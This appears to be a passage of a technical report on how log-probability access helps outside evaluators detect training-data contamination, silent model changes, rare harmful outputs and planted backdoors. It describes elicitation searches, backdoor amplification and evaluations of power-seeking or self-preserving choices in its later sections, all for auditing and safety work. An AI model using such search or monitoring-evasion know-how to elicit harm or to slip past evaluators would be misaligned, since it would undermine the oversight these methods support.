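Programs and proofs aren't the only answers that can be written in several ways. Even a short answer can have more than one correct wording, which Biderman and colleagues call the "Key Problem" of evaluating language models. Suppose a model must say how many minutes there are in an hour and a half, and its possible replies have these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability | Correct |
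|---|---|---|
| "150" | 0.35 | No |
| "90" | 0.28 | Yes |
| "Ninety" | 0.22 | Yes |
| "90 minutes" | 0.15 | Yes |

The model answers correctly 65% of the time, even though its single most likely reply is wrong. An evaluator who counted only "90" as correct would report 28%. An evaluator who marked twenty written replies and recognised all three correct forms would get an estimate close to 65%, with a standard error of about 11 points.

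Tests of dangerous abilities often use agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Success depends on the state of a computer at the end, not on any particular text, and thousands of different sequences of actions may lead to it. The log-probabilities from one attempt show how likely the model was to write those tokens, but not how often it would complete the task, so the evaluator has to run the task repeatedly. Short questions also need repeated runs if the model reasons before answering.

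In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) concluded from interviews and a review of published research that ordinary sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time. They still recommended that developers give trusted researchers access to logits, partly because interviewees expected later evaluations to need more than a record of behaviour. Since 2023, however, reasoning models and agent tasks have reduced the number of tests in which log-probabilities can replace repeated samples.

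For current frontier models, losing log-probabilities mostly makes measuring ability slower and more expensive. Evaluators can't run some older tests in their original form, and they need perhaps ten times as many requests to measure short answers with similar precision. The extra requests become a serious problem when evaluators want to detect a small change between two versions of a model, or when a developer limits the number of requests. Restoring log-probabilities for GPT-6 Astra wouldn't bring back the full saving, because OpenAI offers no setting that makes the model answer without reasoning.

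The lost information about confidence is harder to replace. Evaluators can still check whether the confidence a model states is justified, which is what its users need to know, but they can't check whether its token probabilities predict errors better than its stated confidence does. Kim and Kang found that they did in much smaller models. The developer could test this with data it already has, and an outside evaluator would need only one log-probability for each token of the final answer.

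## Testing for training data and for a changed model

A good test score can mislead if the model saw the questions during training, or if customers get a different model from the one the evaluator tested. Log-probabilities can help an evaluator check for both problems. They are weak evidence about whether a particular text was in the training data, but they are very useful for detecting that a model has changed.

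### Why evaluators look for training data

Membership inference means testing whether a given text was in a model's training data. Evaluators mainly use it to detect benchmark contamination, where test questions leak into the training data and the model can recall answers instead of working them out. They may also use it to check a developer's claim that it kept hazardous or copyrighted material out. Developers have become reluctant to publish what they train on (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023, *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*), so outsiders have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

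The simplest test relies on the fact that training makes the training text more probable. The evaluator calculates the text's average loss, which is minus the average log-probability of its tokens, or the logarithm of its perplexity. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text. But a dull text full of common phrases also has a low loss, even if it is new. Shi and colleagues therefore proposed Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

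$$\mathrm{MinK}(x) = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{x_i \in \text{lowest } K\%} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th token of the text x, and E is the number of tokens in the group. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a familiar one contains fewer. Shi and colleagues found that K = 20 worked best. Here are two invented texts of ten tokens each:

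| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | -1.0, -1.2, -0.8, -1.5, -1.1, -0.9, -1.4, -1.3, -1.6, -1.2 | -0.3, -0.2, -5.0, -0.5, -0.4, -0.3, -4.0, -0.2, -0.6, -0.5 |
| Average loss | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Min-20% Prob | -1.55 | -4.50 |

The loss test can't separate the two texts. Min-K% Prob rates text 1 as more likely to be training text, because text 2 contains two tokens to which the model gave low probabilities.

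Both tests need the log-probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies, and one request per text is enough. A top-k list for the model's own replies is no substitute. Some variants, such as Min-K%++, also need the probabilities of the whole vocabulary to adjust each token's score. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that closed models don't provide these.

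### Early successes and what explained them

Shi and colleagues tested their method, Min-K% Prob, on 394 Wikipedia pages about old events, which the models had probably seen, and 394 pages about events from 2023 onwards, which they couldn't have seen. It had an average AUROC of 0.72, against 0.67 for the loss test (0.5 is no better than guessing). It reached 0.88 on excerpts from books with a version of GPT-3. Shi and colleagues then applied it to 100 other copyrighted books, and it classed more than half of the excerpts as training data in nearly 90% of them.

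In both experiments the unseen texts were newer than the training texts. A test could therefore do well by recognising new names and topics. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed this advantage by drawing both groups from the Pile, a public training set that comes with a held-out portion. They ran five tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. No AUROC exceeded 0.6 except on computer code from GitHub. They then replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones from August 2023 or later, and the scores rose. These are the results for the largest model:

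| Test | Unseen articles from the same period | Newer unseen articles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss minus another model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |

*SoK* (2024) shows that the model itself may contribute little to such results. It examined six datasets whose compilers had sorted texts into "seen" and "unseen" after the fact. A simple word-counting classifier that never queried a language model found strong differences between the two groups in all six.

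Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the poor scores. First, developers usually train on each text about once, among billions of others, so a single text leaves little trace. Second, unseen text partly overlaps with the training data. At least 32% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles from the same period also appeared there, compared with 14% for the newer articles.

Small changes in wording can also make these tests miss training data. Duan and colleagues set a loss threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts, then applied it to training texts in which they had replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning. The threshold flagged only 2% to 3% of them. The tests could therefore miss a lightly reworded exam question, or a close paraphrase of a hazardous paper that stayed in the training data after a developer removed the original. For hazardous material, testing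 the model's knowledge seems more useful than testing whether it was trained on a particular document.

Some researchers still rely on these methods. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used Min-K% Prob to argue that models hadn't seen its new test data, but it states the decision rule backwards, saying that a high score means the text is new. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes another test based on token probabilities, still uses the Wikipedia pages split by date, along with the fairer benchmark from Duan and colleagues.

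### The strongest tests so far

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a much more powerful method, LiRA, would do better. LiRA trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it, and checks which group's losses the target model's loss resembles. The researchers trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, drawing on up to 100 million texts.

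With 128 reference models per attack and one pass through the training data, the best AUROC was 0.699, for a target with 85 million parameters. For the largest target, with about 1 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.553. No external evaluator could run this attack on a frontier model because it requires training dozens of similar models on similar data.

To turn these figures into error rates, suppose the scores of seen and unseen texts both follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the evaluator accepts false alarms on 5% of unseen texts, the test catches about 18% of the training texts at an AUROC of 0.699 and about 7% at 0.553. Even at the higher rate, most flags can be wrong when few of the candidates were in the training data. Among 1,000 documents, 100 of them from the training data, the test would flag 18 correctly and 45 wrongly. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack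 Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar fall in precision under realistic assumptions and recommends LiRA for ranking texts by risk rather than for deciding individual cases.

More detailed outputs haven't solved the problem of detecting training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) compares existing tests on five open models with up to 20 billion parameters. On unaltered texts, Min-K% Prob averaged between 56 and 62, depending on text length, and Min-K%++ averaged between 56 and 60. These are apparently AUROCs multiplied by 100. Min-K%++ needs the full distribution, which Min-K% Prob doesn't, but it scored higher only on the longest texts, by two points.

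Repeated training data is easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUROC for detection rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A benchmark that many websites have copied may therefore be easier to detect than a document that appears only once.

### Testing a whole benchmark at once

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works on language models only when the evaluator tests many documents together. This suits tests for benchmark contamination, because a leak often includes the whole set of questions. On the largest model that Hayes and colleagues attacked, the signal was weak, catching 7% of single texts with 5% false alarms. If 300 questions each carried an independent signal of that strength, and the evaluator knew how unseen questions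 score on average, the evaluator could average all 300 scores and detect a leak about 95% of the time, with the same rate of false alarms.

The hard part is finding out how the model scores on unseen questions, since using newer or easier ones would bring back the flaw in the early experiments. *SoK* proposes a random split as one remedy. An evaluator who writes 600 questions could publish a random half and keep the rest private. If the model later has a clearly lower loss on the published half, those questions likely leaked into its training data.

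An evaluator who has only text output can use the same split to compare the model's accuracy on the two halves. With 300 questions in each half and one answer per question, the difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so only a gap of 8 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. This comparison misses small leaks that log-probabilities might reveal, but it directly measures how much the leak inflates the score, which is usually what the evaluator wants to know.

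Other methods that need only text have greater limitations. Checking whether the model continues a passage word for word detects only well-memorised passages. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well LiRA detected it, so neither method can replace the other. Estimating probabilities by repeated sampling doesn't make Min-K% Prob usable either, because that test depends on the least likely tokens, which sampling measures least accurately. *G-Drift MIA* (2026) cites two published membership tests that use only a language model's output text, but such tests have less information than tests that were already little better than guessing.

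This evidence supports limited access to log-probabilities. An evaluator with a good control group has reason to request the log-probabilities of supplied text, or just the average over each half of a benchmark. The case for providing full distributions is very weak. To check for a single document, a developer could search its own training data. The search would find exact copies far more reliably than any of these statistics, but the evaluator would have to trust it.

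### Whether the tested model is the deployed model

After an evaluation, the developer may train the model further, change its hidden instructions, or compress its weights to save money, all without changing its name. The evaluation may then no longer describe the model being served. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that regulators who assess a model only once assume that the API will keep serving the same model. They also cite three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

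Chauvin and colleagues designed a very cheap way to notice such changes. They send the single letter "x" as the prompt, ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities in the top-k list. Because identical requests give slightly different values, they take ten readings from each period, average each token's log-probability, and calculate

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

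where n is the number of different tokens that appeared and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are token i's averages in the two periods. If two tokens move from -0.50 and -1.20 to -0.56 and -1.10, S is 0.08. To judge whether that is large, they shuffle the 20 readings into two random groups many times. If only 1% of the shuffles give a difference of 0.08 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

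For a controlled test, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by training them further, adding noise or deleting weights. They compared their method with two that need only text. One asks 100 algebra questions from MMLU and compares the accuracy on each question. The other, Model Equality Testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), checks whether replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources. It measures resemblance by counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. The costs below are based on the number of tokens each test used and the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues assumed.

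| Test | Output needed | Requests | AUROC | Smallest share of deleted weights reliably detected | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Top-k list for one token | 20 | 0.915 | 0.1% | $0.0003 |
| Algebra questions | Text | 2,000 | 0.878 | 6% | $0.75 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 500 | 0.670 | 50% | $0.33 |

Chauvin and colleagues give yearly costs of $0.14, $332 and $146, which pay for one round of prompts an hour rather than a complete test every hour. For anyone watching hundreds of models, the gap between these costs decides whether the monitoring happens at all. For an evaluator who wants to check one model before and after release, 75 cents is negligible, and the algebra test's AUROC is close enough to the best one that their confidence intervals overlap. However, the evaluator loses sensitivity to small changes. The cost also rises for reasoning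 models. If each algebra answer took 1,000 tokens, the test would cost about $24 at the same prices.

Gao and colleagues' method performed better in their own experiments than in this comparison, because they tested for larger changes. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, it detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It detected a mild reduction to 16-bit precision much less often. When comparing replies character by character, it detected about three-quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models and all other substitutions of one model for another.

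### What monitoring has found

Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial endpoints advertised as serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, replies from the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed from the official models' replies on both mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service as honest, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor chose.

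Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They flagged only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, so random variation is an unlikely cause. Thirty-four of the suspected changes involved models whose weights anyone can download, and none involved the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of what had changed. When they asked providers about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

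An alarm shows only that something has changed, which could be a retrained model or just new hardware. An evaluator who tested a model before release, perhaps with some safeguards off, should expect the public version to differ and would need the developer to explain why. A provider could also cheat by recognising the monitoring prompt and returning old values. But the method's main limit is access to log-probabilities. In 2025, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. GPT-6 Astra returns none, so outsiders can't monitor it this way.

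### Identifying a model from its outputs

The geometry behind the last-layer attack can show what kind of change took place. In the earlier toy model, every logit vector has the form (a, b, a + b, 2a − b), because all the vectors lie in one plane. If a new vector breaks that pattern, the last layer has changed. Finlayson and colleagues worked out what each combination would mean:

| Log-probabilities | Space the logit vectors occupy | Likely cause |
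|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden instructions, or further training that left the last layer alone |
| Different | Slightly different, in a few directions | LoRA, a cheap method of further training |
| Different | Different | Further training of the whole model |

They tested the idea on an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model. The output fitted the space of that checkpoint and of no other, not even the ones just before and after it. For a model like GPT-3.5, they estimated that mapping the space would cost $512, or $2,724 if the API switched between four slightly different versions. Once the space is mapped, a check needs slightly more than h entries of a new vector, since any h numbers would fit. With a top-five list and logit bias, getting those entries takes just over 1,000 requests and costs about half a cent at the same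 prices.

This pattern is easy to fake, because anyone who has mapped the space can invent vectors in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* uses a stricter pattern, the ellipsoid that normalisation produces within that space. Suppose the toy model rescales its internal vectors to a length of 1. The logits (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, 0.4) lie on the ellipsoid, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The logits (0.6, 0.6, 1.2, 0.6) lie in the plane but not on the ellipsoid, because 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72.

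One full distribution is enough to run the check, without the prompt. In tests on four open models and an earlier checkpoint of one of them, the true source always fitted best, by several orders of magnitude. Forging a signature requires recovering the ellipsoid, which for gpt-3.5-turbo would take about 10.8 million distributions and $150,000. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the calculation alone might take thousands of years with known methods, according to the paper's rough extrapolation.

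The paper suggests that a law could require developers to share their ellipsoids with a trusted third party. If a developer then denied that its model had produced a harmful reply, the third party could check the reply's log-probabilities against the ellipsoid. It would need the parameters of the last layer, including the matrix that Carlini and colleagues partly extracted. The check would miss some changes that matter to a safety evaluator, because new hidden instructions, or further training that left the last layer unchanged, could alter a model's behaviour without changing the ellipsoid. Log-probability tracking could detect both kinds of change.

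An API that prevents outsiders from collecting long logit vectors blocks the last-layer attack and both geometric checks, because they all use the same structure in those vectors. Tracking changes to the model requires much less data. A developer could return a short list of log-probabilities for one token after each of a few agreed prompts, with no logit bias. This might reveal the model's number format but wouldn't supply the vectors needed to recover its last layer. For a reasoning model, that token would normally belong to the hidden chain of thought, but a single position would reveal very little of it. Returning no log-probabilities at all also protects the last layer, but it removes the cheapest evidence that the developer has changed the model since the evaluation.

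## Finding rare and hidden behaviour

A model might do something dangerous only once in a million replies, or only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Sampling is a slow way to find such behaviour. If each reply has a probability p of showing it, a test of n replies will miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 3/p replies, or three million for a one-in-a-million behaviour. Likewise, after 10,000 harmless replies, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that p is below about 1 in 3,300.

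Even very rare behaviour matters in a popular product. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. It would average one harmful reply a day and produce at least one on about 63% of days.

If an evaluator can write down the harmful reply in advance, log-probabilities let them measure how likely it is without sampling. A server that scores supplied text computes the reply's probability in a single pass, which takes no longer for a one-in-a-trillion reply than for a likely one.

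### Why one wording gives only a lower bound

Like a correct answer, a harmful reply can usually be worded in many ways, so the probability of a behaviour B is a sum over every reply y that shows it:

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} p(y \mid x)$$

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives two sentences that contain the same instructions for making a toxic gas but name the ingredients in a different order. Suppose a model could give such instructions in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The behaviour would have a probability of one in a million, but the probability of any single wording would underestimate it by a factor of 10,000. Long replies make this worse. If the model gives each token of a 50-token reply a probability of 0.6, the whole reply has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹².

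Scoring more wordings of a harmful reply raises the lower bound on its probability, but the evaluator can't know how many wordings they have missed. So although a high score for one harmful reply shows that a model is unsafe, a low score is little evidence that it is safe.

Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of a single key word, given the start of the harmful sentence. These probabilities are larger, but they aren't lower bounds on the probability of the behaviour, because the model might almost never write that start. They are most relevant where users can write the beginning of the model's reply.

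### Sampling from a less safe copy

An evaluator who can't list the wordings can make them more common instead. Importance sampling draws k replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, then weights each reply to correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{P}(B \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to the reply, and h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the copy writes a harmful reply half the time and the original does so once in a million replies. Each harmful reply from the copy then counts as 2 × 10⁻⁶ on average instead of 1, and the estimate is one in a million.

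Angell and colleagues tried this on five open models. They started by measuring the problem with brute force, drawing 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests and using another model to judge them:

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, most likely reply only | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
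| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" reply to about 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

The researchers made the copies by altering the models' activations as the models ran. They kept each copy close to the original by blending both models' next-token probabilities or by letting the original finish a reply that the copy had begun. The estimates mostly matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Estimating a probability of about 1 in 10,000 took 500 replies, a number that would have given brute-force sampling only a 5% chance of finding a single example.

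An accurate estimate for one request may be a poor guide to the next. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. No one could check the lower figure directly, because 10,000 ordinary replies are far too few for a chance that small.

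Angell and colleagues needed the weights to build their copies, but the correction uses only the log-probability of each reply under both models. They mention prompting as another way to make an unsafe version. In principle, an evaluator could sample replies under an altered prompt and then score them under the original one. This would need only sampled text and log-probabilities for text the evaluator supplies. The paper leaves methods that don't need the weights to future work.

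None of the tested models reasoned before answering. The formula extends to reasoning models, but the weight then includes the probability of the entire chain of thought, so the developer would have to score text that it usually hides. Long chains also make the weights unstable. If the copy's log-probabilities are 0.01 higher per token than the original's, the correction is a factor of 2.7 for a 100-token reply and about 5 × 10²¹ for a 5,000-token chain.

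### Estimating from inside the model

Wu and Hilton posed a related problem in 2024, in which the randomness comes from the prompt instead of the reply. The model always picks its most likely token, and the aim is to estimate how often a random prompt x from some distribution D makes it pick a particular token t:

$$q_t = \Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t]$$

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests several methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The benchmark uses tiny models of one, two and four layers, eight kinds of prompt, and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton estimated the reference probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts of each kind. That many prompts would produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion token, so the rarest reference values are rough.

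Wu and Hilton proposed two ways to estimate the probability that a model produces a rare token. The first searches for prompts that produce the token and uses importance sampling to correct for the search. It often finds no such prompt for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. The second, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each internal vector into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder, then recombines parts from different vectors, so a thousand vectors give a million combinations. QLD avoids estimates of zero, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, it overestimated the probabilities of the rarest tokens.

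Parulekar and Liu added a method that estimates the rare event's probability in steps. It starts with many internal vectors, keeps those that bring the target token closest to having the highest logit, creates new vectors similar to those, and repeats until the target token has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each step. If one in ten vectors is kept at each of six steps, the estimated probability is one in a million.

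When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD did better when the score penalised underestimates much more, because of its upward bias. An evaluator looking for catastrophic behaviour might well prefer that bias. Both methods need the model's internal vectors and its output projection matrix, so log-probabilities can't replace white-box access here. These tests are also very different from evaluating a frontier model, since the "behaviour" was a single token.

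### Forecasting behaviour at deployment scale

A developer may test a thousand prompts and then serve billions. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict the worst prompts in a large set from a small sample. They call the chance that a prompt produces the target behaviour its elicitation probability, and define Q(n) as the value that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggests that for many distributions

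$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\, n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fitted them to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the log-probability by the same factor. In this invented example, the evaluator measures the first two rows, finds a factor of 0.7, and extrapolates the rest:

| Prompts (n) | log Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
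| 100 | -20.0 | 1 in 490 million |
| 1,000 | -14.0 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | -9.8 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 100,000 | -6.9 | 1 in 950 |
| 1,000,000 | -4.8 | 1 in 120 |

In this example, sampling a thousand replies to each of the first thousand prompts would probably produce no examples of the behaviour, although the log-probabilities already show the trend.

In the main test, Jones and colleagues generated prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They fixed one harmful reply per substance and scored each prompt by how likely versions of Claude were to give that reply. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the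 72% figure, those outside a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

They also tested whether different system prompts would lead Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 5 percentage points. An evaluator could repeat this with a top-k list, because each answer is a single choice.

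The Claude API doesn't return log-probabilities, so outsiders would have to forecast from sampled text. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 prompts and at least 100 replies to each. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Text can therefore replace log-probabilities for this purpose, but the test took at least a million replies, whereas log-probabilities would have required 10,000 scoring passes. Sampling also gives no information about prompts whose elicitation probability is too low to show up in a few hundred replies.

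The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones, but attackers who adapt to the model will try to find prompts that don't. The forecasts also extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* adds that the trend may reflect how the prompts in a dataset vary rather than how a model's replies vary in a given situation.

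### Searching for prompts that raise the probability

An evaluator can search for a prompt that triggers bad behaviour instead of waiting for one to turn up. With text alone, the search gets almost no feedback while the behaviour is still rare. Suppose the target reply has a probability of one in a billion under one prompt and one in ten million under another. A thousand samples from each will almost certainly not include it, so the prompts look equally harmless. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can see that the second prompt is a hundred times more likely to produce the reply.

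In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this search. They first trained an investigator model to work backwards from a behaviour to prompts that might cause it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for prompts that made the behaviour more likely.

The non-profit lab Transluce later developed a reward for behaviours that an evaluator can describe but can't write out word for word. In her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explained that rare behaviours leave reinforcement learning with very little reward to learn from. Her team therefore draws replies from a separate proposal model and uses them to calculate a lower bound on the behaviour, called the propensity bound. A standard bound of this kind is

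$$\log P(B \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\right]$$

where q is a proposal model that writes only replies showing the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour has two possible wordings, with probabilities of 3 and 1 in a million, so that the true total is 4 in a million. A proposal model that always writes the likelier one gives a bound of 3 in a million, the same as scoring that wording alone. If it writes each half the time, the bound is about 3.5 in a million. It reaches 4 when the proposal model uses the two wordings in the same ratio as the target.

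Transluce used its bound to train agents that write realistic prompts for open-weight models, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, according to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. The developer of a closed model would have to supply the log-probabilities, which an attacker could also use to guide a search.

### Amplifying the difference between two checkpoints

All the methods so far require the evaluator to name the behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that tests written by people can cover only risks someone has already thought of. Comparing a new version of a model with an older one can show what changed without the evaluator having to guess what to look for.

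Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a simple way to do this with logits:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

The sampler picks a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models again, and continues in this way to the end of the reply. Suppose tokens A to C have logits of 3, 2 and 1 in both versions, while training raised D's logit from -8 to -5:

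| Source | D's logit | Chance of D |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | -8 | 1 in 90,000 |
| New model | -5 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Amplified, α = 1 | -2 | 1 in 220 |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 1 | 1 in 12 |

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on three kinds of change in small open models:

| Model | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B after training on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
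| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a planted backdoor, without its trigger phrase | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

For the first model, the figures are the rates of harmful replies to a question about marriage, a topic unrelated to its medical training. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful reply, an evaluator would need about 30,000 replies without amplification and 90 with it. OLMo's rate is for complying with one harmful request. By the end of its training run, OLMo complied in 1 out of 100 replies without amplification, so amplification had revealed a real change early.

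The amplified rates come from an exaggerated version of the new model that nobody will deploy, so they don't measure how often the new model itself misbehaves. Too high an α also makes the exaggerated version's replies incoherent. An evaluator who finds a worrying reply this way can compute its probability under the real model, which gives a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour.

Log-probabilities work as well as logits here, but the sampler needs the full distribution from both models. In the toy example, a top-three list would leave out D, the only token that changed. A 500-token reply requires 500 distributions from each model, so a few dozen replies could provide enough distributions for the last-layer attack. The evaluator also needs access to the old checkpoint, which the developer may never have released.

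Other methods also use logit differences. *Diff Mining* compares a fine-tuned model's logits with those of its base model and lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more or less likely. These tokens can reveal what the model learned even when the input text is unrelated to the fine-tuning. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* amplifies the difference between two reasoning paths instead of two checkpoints, so it may not need the older model.

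*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* estimates a rare behaviour's probability by mixing the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version altered to stop refusing requests, rather than by exaggerating the difference between the two models. In mixtures close to the altered version, the model complies often enough to count, and extrapolating the trend gives an estimate for the original. This method also requires logits from both models.

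### What planted behaviours show about access

Researchers can test auditing methods by training a model to behave badly in a known way and checking whether an auditor finds it. Auditors that see only the model's text do well in these tests. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also noticed unplanned behaviour in Claude 4 that Anthropic later described in the model's system card.

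In other tests on planted behaviours, an auditing agent did best with black-box tools, though white-box tools sometimes helped. Models that had learned the planted behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and further adversarial training made auditing harder.

Deeper access doesn't necessarily help evaluators compare two models, either. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a method based on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features, with one that uses a language model to find differences. They performed about equally well, and the second method tended to find more abstract differences in behaviour. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* cites similar results and describes a simple agent that looks for differences between two models and then checks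 them.

The next table puts the main results side by side. They come from different models and tasks, so it can't rank the methods.

| Access | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Anthropic | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |
| Full distributions from two checkpoints | Goodfire | Made a planted behaviour 100 times as common in samples |
| Log-probabilities and control of activations | Angell and colleagues | Estimated known behaviours with 10 to 20 times fewer replies than text |
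| Activations | *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* | Performed about as well as a language-model method |

Goodfire's backdoor test gives the clearest figure for what log-probabilities add to text. With amplification, an evaluator needed about 150 replies, rather than 15,000, for a 95% chance of seeing an example. An evaluator with a reasonable budget could still draw 15,000 short replies without amplification. But a behaviour a thousand times rarer would require 15 million, and the test might then be practical only with log-probabilities.

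None of these tests gave auditors log-probabilities first and deeper access afterwards, so there is no comparable figure for how much activations or weights add to log-probabilities. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses the term black-box for a method that amplifies logit differences, which can mislead because an API that returns only text can't support that method. When evaluators can sample freely, the planted-behaviour tests give only weak support to Charnock and colleagues' claim that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss dangerous abilities.

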